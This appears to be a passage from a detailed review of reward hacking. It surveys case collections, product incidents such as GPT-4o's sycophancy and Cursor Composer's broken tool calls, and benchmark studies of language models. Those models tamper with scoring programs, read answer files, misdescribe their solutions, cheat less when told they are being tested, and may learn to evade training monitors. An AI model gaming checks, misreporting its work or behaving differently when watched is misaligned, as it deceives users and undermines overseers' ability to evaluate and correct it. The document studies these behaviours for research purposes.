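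Stopping early is another way to get some benefit from a flawed reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule that they had derived from the angle between the rewards, and it prevented the drop in every case. But the rule guards against every true reward within the given angle, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising. It gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment:

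| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early |
|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% |
| Branching trees | 20–21% |
| Grid with rewards at the exits | 29–31% |
| Grid with a free path to the goal | 41% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% |

Losses from stopping early varied widely around the averages. In the random environments, half of the cases lost 0.1% or less, and in some cases stopping early gained true reward. Since only 19.3% of the cases had a drop to prevent, a designer who always used the rule would often lose some true reward without preventing a drop. That may still be worthwhile where a drop would be dangerous.

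Developers of language models more often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee for one penalty of this kind, but in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments the usual penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given distance, but did not measurably raise the gold score.

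Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that look for bad policies by comparing a new policy's choices with those of a smaller network known to behave acceptably. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result for a single task was 89%, but every detector they reported in the main comparison fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. For the epidemic policies, one detector scored 88% and another 45%, and a designer without access to the true reward could not have known which was more accurate.

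## Documented cases of gaming and what a collection of them can show

Collections of documented cases mostly contain gaming that surprised the designers, whereas in most of the experiments with known true rewards, researchers had planted the fault or already knew about it. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that such behaviours are common and that they had collected around 60 examples. These examples show that gaming happens, but not how often, because they could come from a field where it is rare or from one where it is routine.

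### The main collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the best-known list in April 2018 with 30 examples, many of them from earlier lists. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and she decides whether it qualifies. The system must use a clear trick to satisfy the stated objective without solving the problem the designer had in mind. Poor performance alone does not qualify.

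The list had doubled by April 2020 and then grew more slowly. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy whose latest case dates from 2021, has 62 entries. A copy with cases up to 2023 has 69. (Its title, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, is misleading, because the entries are cases of specification gaming.)

The rule for including a case leaves a lot to judgement. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell an undesirable trick from a welcome new solution. Laidlaw (2025) remarks in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that "you kind of know it when you see it".

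*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of programs or designs, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat this for many generations. The fitness function, which assigns the scores, plays the same role as a reward. The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published a "greatest hits" selection of 32 anecdotes. Only two of the paper's four categories, misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, are about gaming. The other two cover legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers and unexpected similarities to biology.

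The collections overlap, so adding up their entries would count some cases twice. At least 17 of the 62 entries in the earlier copy of Krakovna's list also appear in Lehman and colleagues' paper. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) opens with three more cases from the list before turning to recent ones, most of which involve language models cheating on tests.

Rogero also applies the term more broadly than Krakovna does. One of his cases did not involve reinforcement learning. A model trained on labelled chest scans learned to predict pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from.

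### What the 69 entries contain

Krakovna's list is not mainly about reinforcement learning. In the later copy, 26 entries involve evolutionary algorithms or simulated evolution, 24 involve ordinary reinforcement learning, and five involve agents trained on a reward learned from people's judgements. Another seven are about language models, three are about a game-playing program called PlayFun, and four fit none of these groups.

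The entries also differ in what went wrong. This is a rough count, since some cases could go in more than one row:

| Flaw | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score omits or mismeasures part of the task | 27 | A pancake robot, scored on the pancake's time off the ground, throws it as high as it can |
| A game, simulator or other program has an exploitable fault | 21 | Simulated creatures twitch to build up calculation errors and swim impossibly fast |
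| A learned reward or learned model of the world is wrong | 8 | An agent earns reward for shots that barely miss a spider |
| A reward for intermediate steps pays better than finishing | 3 | A football robot vibrates against the ball to touch it as often as possible |
| Other or unclear | 10 | A programming error reverses the sign of a language model's reward |

Only four of the 69 cases come from products in public use, and none is a clear example of a flawed reward. Two involve Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and insisted to another that a past date was in the future. The list gives the chatbot's misspecified goal as predicting the next word. The third is Galactica, a language model from Meta that invented scientific papers. The fourth is the video game Elite Dangerous, where computer-controlled ships acquired extremely powerful weapons, but the earlier copy quotes an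 explanation attributing this to a networking fault.

Some databases don't clearly separate research from real-world use. The AI Incident Database, for example, labels OpenAI's 2016 boat-racing case "post-deployment", although it was only a research experiment.

Going by the source dates in the list, two of the cases are from the 1980s, eight from the 1990s, six from the 2000s, 44 from the 2010s and nine from 2020 to 2023. Nearly half (33) are from 2017 to 2019, around the time Krakovna started the list. More researchers were training agents in those years than before, which explains some of the increase. But reinforcement learning did not become less common after 2019, so the fall in new entries probably reflects people putting less effort into finding and submitting cases.

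### Four cases from research

The most famous entry comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players race boats but earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

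OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people for feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from similar games, but it did not report trying any of these on the boat. The points were the game's own score, which OpenAI had taken as a proxy for racing well. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward, but OpenAI had not added them to speed up learning.

The reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had much the same fault, since it didn't penalize riding away from the goal. In Krakovna's list the bicycle circles the goal, but in the original paper, as quoted by Klassen, it circles the starting point. The error doesn't change the lesson, but it shows that a collection, as a second-hand source, can get details wrong.

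In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting such errors with further feedback. That would work only if the evaluator could see the error, which here would probably require another camera angle.

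Other cases needed several repairs. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with small computer programs that copy themselves. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

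Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. His third fix, which worked, was to track copying speeds along each line of descent during the experiment and delete any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

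### Rewards that misfired in products

Companies' own accounts provide better evidence about products. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

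Some invented numbers show how this can happen when each signal is useful by itself. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the total rewards are

candid: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

At w = 0.25, the candid answer scores 0.925 and the flattering one 0.825. The ranking reverses once w passes 0.5, even though neither signal has become less accurate, and at w = 1 the flattering answer leads by 1.5 to 1.3.

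Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

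OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year, so it withdrew one in five, or one in six if that total excludes the withdrawn update. That is too few updates to give a useful failure rate, and the others may have had faults that nobody noticed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed this in November but did not find the cause until after the launch of GPT-5.4, a few months later.

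The cause was a reward for sounding like the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned a goblin or gremlin than if it did not. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT:

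(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to answers with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answer. OpenAI had reused some of the models' answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures. The harm was trivial, but the case shows how a small bias in one reward can affect answers that the reward never scored. It was also unusually easy to investigate, because the word "goblin" is easy to count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers would be much harder to trace.

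The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects customers' interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scored 1 point, failure scored −1 and a discarded example scored 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a valid call would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so a broken call would score higher. The same would be true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

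Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing, however many questions it asked. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

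The training helped overall despite these flaws. In a comparison run with customers, the improved version of Composer 1.5 made 2.28% more edits that stayed in the code, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, but also harder to get away with, because users who need to get work done are likely to reject tricks that would pass a benchmark. This is plausible for tricks that annoy users, but user feedback offers little protection against tricks they like, as the GPT-4o trial shows.

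### From a list of cases to a rate

To estimate how common gaming is from a collection, one needs to know how many projects could have produced a case and what share of the real cases the collection contains. If N is the number of projects, k the number of known cases and r the share of gaming cases that reach the collection, then

rate of gaming = k / (N × r)

Suppose there are 80 known cases among 100,000 projects, with at most one case per project. Both numbers are invented.

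| Share of cases that reach the collection | Projects with gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 160 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 80% |

The same 80 cases are compatible with gaming being very rare or almost universal. If every case is genuine, they establish only a minimum rate of 0.08%, which would be the actual rate if the collection were complete. Even this minimum depends on N, which nobody knows. If N were 20,000 projects instead of 100,000, every rate would be five times as high, and the last row would be impossible because its rate would exceed 100%.

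A case of gaming enters a collection only if someone notices it, then decides to publish it, and a collector finds and accepts it. If the chances of these three steps are 90%, 70% and 80%, about half of all cases get through. If they are 50%, 10% and 20%, only 1% do. Neither set of numbers is absurd, yet the estimates of total cases they give from the same collection differ by a factor of 50.

Researchers often notice gaming because a result is too good. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were not jumping. They had long, thin bodies with a heavy top, and they toppled over so that the foot swung into the air. He might never have looked if the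 trick had improved scores by only 5%.

The second stage probably removes many cases, because a designer who finds a loophole during trial and error usually just closes it. In Booth and colleagues' survey, seven of 24 reward designers had done this. If that share held for all 100,000 imaginary projects, designers would have noticed and closed a loophole in about 29,000 of them, and a collection of 80 cases would include about one in 360 of those. The survey is too small and selective for a serious estimate, but it suggests that the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the top one.

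Lehman and colleagues give the same account of evolutionary computing. They write that most unexpected results went unpublished because researchers saw them as distractions from their research question, fixed the bugs and moved on. The stories survived mainly as jokes in talks and research groups. They also call a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people. This claim is about the share of surprises that come from such a mismatch, not how many experiments contain one.

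At the last stage, Lehman and colleagues used about a third of the 90 submissions, openly looking for the best stories. This selection affects the mix of cases as well as their number. Suppose the 8,000 gaming projects in the third row of the table consist of 1,000 striking cases and 7,000 dull ones. If 5% of the striking cases and one in 233 of the dull ones reach the collection, it will contain 50 striking cases and 30 dull ones. Striking cases would make up 63% of the collection but only 13% of all gaming. The table of flaws in Krakovna's list has the same weakness. A creature that exploits a physics error to shoot into the air is more likely to get an entry than a delivery robot that takes a slightly longer route because its reward undervalues time.

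Company accounts are probably even more selective. All three accounts from OpenAI and Cursor describe problems that the company had found, could explain, and had fixed or was fixing. The public could also see the flattery and the goblins, so staying silent would not have kept them secret. A company has much less reason to publish a fault it can't fix, or one that only its own engineers would see.

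Some errors make gaming look more common than it is. A few entries in Krakovna's list are doubtful, such as the weapons in Elite Dangerous and an agent that makes a key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge, which may be an intended feature of the game. But even if a third of the 80 hypothetical cases were mistakes, the estimates would fall by a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about reporting.

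Adding cases to a collection does not solve the problem, because it changes k but leaves N and r unknown. A deliberate search for failures has a similar weakness. Anthropic estimates how often the failures it found in tests of AI models occur, but advises caution because it had aimed the search at interesting failures. It is better to choose the rewards or runs first and then check all of them. Knox and colleagues did this for most of their checks on driving rewards, and researchers do it when they measure exploit rates.

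### What the cases have in common

The collections do show that gaming occurs with more than one algorithm and in more than one period. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, and they became tall and rigid and fell over. He fixed this by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed. In 2018, a reinforcement learning agent that could change its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. The two algorithms were quite different, but both scores counted distance covered by falling as if the body had walked it.

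The earliest case in Krakovna's list is Eurisko, a program that designed fleets for a war game in the early 1980s. It won a competition two years in a row, once by spending its whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. Other entries involve circuit design, code repair, chemistry, image generation and article summaries. The physical robots are mostly small laboratory machines, so the list offers little evidence about vehicles or industrial equipment.

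One of the flaws that recur in very different settings is a reward that the system can collect again and again without getting closer to the goal. The bicycle and the boat both went in circles because of this flaw. In a 2019 experiment with the game Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over.

Another problem is a grader that gives good scores to missing work. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty code, had to fix a sorting program so that its output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file, and the test then gave perfect marks to every program. When researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.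 More than a decade later, broken tool calls worked in much the same way for Composer, a commercial product.

A third recurring flaw is that the judge sees only part of the result. The camera could not show whether the robot hand was touching the object, and a thumbs-up did not measure whether flattery was good for the user. People supplied the feedback in both cases, so using human judgement instead of a formula does not remove the problem.

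Faults in simulators account for 21 of the 69 entries. Krakovna and colleagues argue that these entries matter even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because designers can make similar false assumptions about the real world. For example, a system that directs real traffic might depend on the assumption that the routing software has no security holes. None of the 21 entries involves a system operating in the physical world, so the list supports this argument only by analogy.

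## How often language models exploit the scoring

Researchers can measure how often a language model exploits the scoring by giving it a fixed set of tasks and counting how many of its attempts do so. A collection of cases can't provide this rate because it doesn't include the total number of attempts. Published exploit rates range from 0% to 100%, with both extremes reported for one model, GPT-6 Astra.

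### One model on two sets of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an early count in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It had examined OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before the model's release. METR counted a run as an exploit if o3 tried to raise its score by means other than doing the task, for example by altering the scoring program or finding a stored copy of the answer.

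On HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

METR suggests that the main reason may be that o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have steered the model towards bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked with different supporting software.

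Some of the gap may arise because METR searched for exploits more thoroughly on RE-Bench. Its staff looked at suspiciously high scores there, and wherever they found an exploit, they read every run in that family of tasks. Reading every run turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low. On HCAST, another language model picked out suspicious runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, the score method found three exploits and the language model found four, with two in common, for a total of five. If the methods miss cases independently, there should be about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 exploits, including one that neither method found. These numbers are tiny, but METR also warned that it may have found far fewer exploits than there were.

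o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR treats the cheating as behavior the model learned in training, where it presumably received reward for similar tasks.

### Tests with ordinary weaknesses

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark tested 13 models on multi-step computing tasks and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. The models had to clean data, search logs, speed up programs and rebuild damaged files, and every task had an honest solution. Thaman planted no exploits, but left the scoring program and some grading files where the models could open them, as public benchmarks commonly do.

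A program then searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit, such as reading answers in the grading files, altering the evaluation or faking the output of a skipped step. A run could count as an exploit even if its final answer was right. The exploit rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

To check the program, Thaman read 50 runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. This result is reassuring but not conclusive. If 6% of all unflagged runs had contained an exploit, the true average would be nearly twice the reported 6.5%, but a sample of 50 would still include no exploits about one time in twenty.

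The smallest rates also seem too precise for the sample size described. Ten versions of six steps give 60 observations per model in each family of tasks, plus a few longer chains of tasks. One exploit in 60 is 1.7%, yet the paper lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% by family for one model. Either the samples were larger than described or the figures come from some kind of averaging. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates in the list.

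### Tests with planted shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in every task. An AI agent had to write a program that made predictions from a table of data, and improve the program's score on a public test set. The shortcut raised that score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the rows came in groups, like readings from the same device, and each group had its own random offset. A program could do very well on the public test by looking up a group's average in the training data, because both contained the same groups. The lookup was useless on the hidden data, which contained only new groups.

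Two language models judged whether each submitted program relied on the shortcut. Over about 180 runs per agent, the rate of shortcut use averaged 57.1% across the seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%).

Not everyone would call all of this cheating. In half the runs, the instructions only asked for the best score, and a statistician who expected the same devices to turn up again would use the group averages. In the other half, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%, which is harder to excuse. The judges were also lenient in one task, where agents often used the public test's answers to compare candidate programs. The instructions forbade this in every run, but the judges counted it as an exploit only if it affected the submitted program in a way that failed on the hidden data.

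*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used software instead of judges to detect exploits. Twelve models played text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system that contained planted exploits, including a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code and a copy of the opponent's instructions. The software recorded an exploit whenever a model opened a forbidden file, used the bug or tampered with the opponent's instructions. Each run consisted of three games in a row and counted as an exploit if any game contained one.

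The rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, models used the bug in 34.8% of runs but tampered with the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. Automatic detection shows what a model did but not whether it was wrong, so a model that opens the solution file while looking through the folders counts as cheating even if it never uses the answer.

The samples were small here too. Most of GPT-5.4's 8.5% comes from the planted bugs, which it exploited in 28% of runs, or about seven out of 25.

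### The same four models in both tests

Four models took part in both studies:

| Model | BaitBench | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated more than three times as often as Kimi K2.5 in the first test but half as often in the second. The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Four models are too few to show that the two tests are unrelated in general, but the results do show that a model's exploit rate depends on the tasks used to measure it.

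Kimi's rate on BaitBench is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the remaining runs, its rate was 46.8%, still the lowest of the four models but close to GPT-5.4's.

### What goes into a rate

Leaving false alarms aside, a measured exploit rate is roughly the product of four things:

measured rate = share of tasks with an exploit × chance that the model finds it × chance that the model then uses it × chance that the judge catches it

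The measured rate of exploitation can be about 11 times higher in one set of tasks than in another, even if the model is equally likely to use an exploit it finds. Suppose a model uses 40% of the exploits it finds. In one set, a fifth of the tasks contain an exploit, the model finds half of them, and the judge catches 80% of the cases where the model uses one. The measured rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2%. In another set, every task has a planted exploit, the model finds 90% of them, and the software catches every use, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

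Measured rates of exploitation rise when researchers plant an exploit or let the model see the scoring program. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit by the security company Dreadnode, which individually reviewed 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. When the models were given no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. According to Kouremetis, the US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

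Some of this difference comes from the denominators. In Dreadnode's audit, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so they cheated successfully in 15.4% of all runs, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. The models and conditions may also have differed, so the comparison cannot show how much cheating NIST missed.

### Harder tasks and impossible ones

Models cheat more when honest work gets harder. Thaman made a second version of each task with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but with the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution now took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these:

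| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but a model that showed no exploits on easy tasks may still exploit the scoring on hard ones. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check.

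Other tests gave similar results. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more when games were harder, such as Wordle with fewer guesses. On BaitBench, the exploitation rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data make an honest prediction easier. The device-group task was an exception, since looking up the averages remained the easiest way to get a high score.

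Some tests can be passed only by cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, most of them unrelated to programming. In two programming settings, one of the tests expects a wrong output, so a correct program fails, and a model's pass rate is its exploit rate. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All the leading models they tested cheated at least occasionally in most of the settings, Grok 4 the most and the two Claude models the least.

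Exploits are easy to recognise when a task is impossible, but a model may appear to cheat only because it has no way to report the problem. In a data-entry setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left out the description of one task and counted a model as cheating if it invented an answer. When they told models that they could skip a task they were unable to do, the cheating rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for the others. A similar option in the programming settings reduced cheating less.

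In one setting, which has no forbidden action, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the exploit is to withhold the link from angry customers. The exploit rate is the percentage of angry customers who don't get the link minus the percentage of satisfied customers who don't. If a model withholds it from 30% of angry customers and 10% of satisfied ones, its exploit rate is 20%. Negative differences count as zero, so a model that treats everyone alike can still get a small positive rate by chance.

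### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, the main method for teaching models to reason, appears to make them exploit the scoring more often. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. In Thaman's benchmark, V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also lacked V3's training on examples, which may have taught V3 to do what users want.

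Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which a developer had made the second model by training the first one further. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled in the programming settings but rose by 43% in the others.

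Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat before the extra training. Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort cheated more at the higher level, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

Reinforcement learning does not always lead to frequent cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning. Thaman suggests that other training had suppressed cheating, at least while the honest solution remained manageable.

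### Instructions, better-protected tests and other agents

Language models that exploit the scoring often seem able to recognize that the user doesn't want this, so misunderstanding the task is probably not the only cause. After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, which made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 attempts.

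A general warning also did little on BaitBench, lowering the average cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated somewhat more often with the warning. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it had no effect.

More specific instructions worked better. In the sales setting, forbidding the particular exploit in the prompt brought the rate close to zero, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that designers seldom know every exploit in advance. Dreadnode's strictest prompt, a list of forbidden behaviours with a warning of automatic failure, cut what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

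The largest effect came from defining one phrase. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "ability" and left a chess program within reach. The model used the program in all 20 attempts without mentioning it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but a reversal this complete is very unlikely to be chance. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the program as part of its ability. If so, the original 100% reflects the ambiguous instruction at least as much as a willingness to cheat.

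Designers can also protect the test. Thaman restricted the files that models could open, shielded the scoring program, and checked each step separately. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% against 82.8%). They worked better than most prompts and don't depend on the model following instructions. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

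How often an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Testing agents alone could therefore seriously underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

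### The newest models

The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker gives the figures for the two GPT-6.2 models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in this table, and the others come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

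| Model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Each variant of a scenario ran only five times, so the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). Gray Swan's definition also covers more than tricking a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The company funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

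Newer models can do much better than older ones from the same company on the same test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even larger improvement on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

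Measured rates are therefore falling, at least for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some tests. The decline is only weak evidence that the models have stopped cheating, because GPT-6 Astra's 0% comes from a test that its own developer built after a known incident, and the same model used the chess program in all of Hoang's first 20 attempts.

Results for the two newest Claude models disagree in a similar way. Gray Swan reports the same rate for both, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that on another benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first, peralice suspected that the grader had flagged Fable 5.2 by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the code used different numbers from those in the descriptions.

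Training against cheating may also make it harder to find. A common remedy is to penalise any exploit that a monitor detects during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A later test that relies on a similar monitor would show a lower rate of cheating whether or not the model cheated less.

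### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is in a test may behave better there than elsewhere. To measure this, peralice added one sentence to the start of a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

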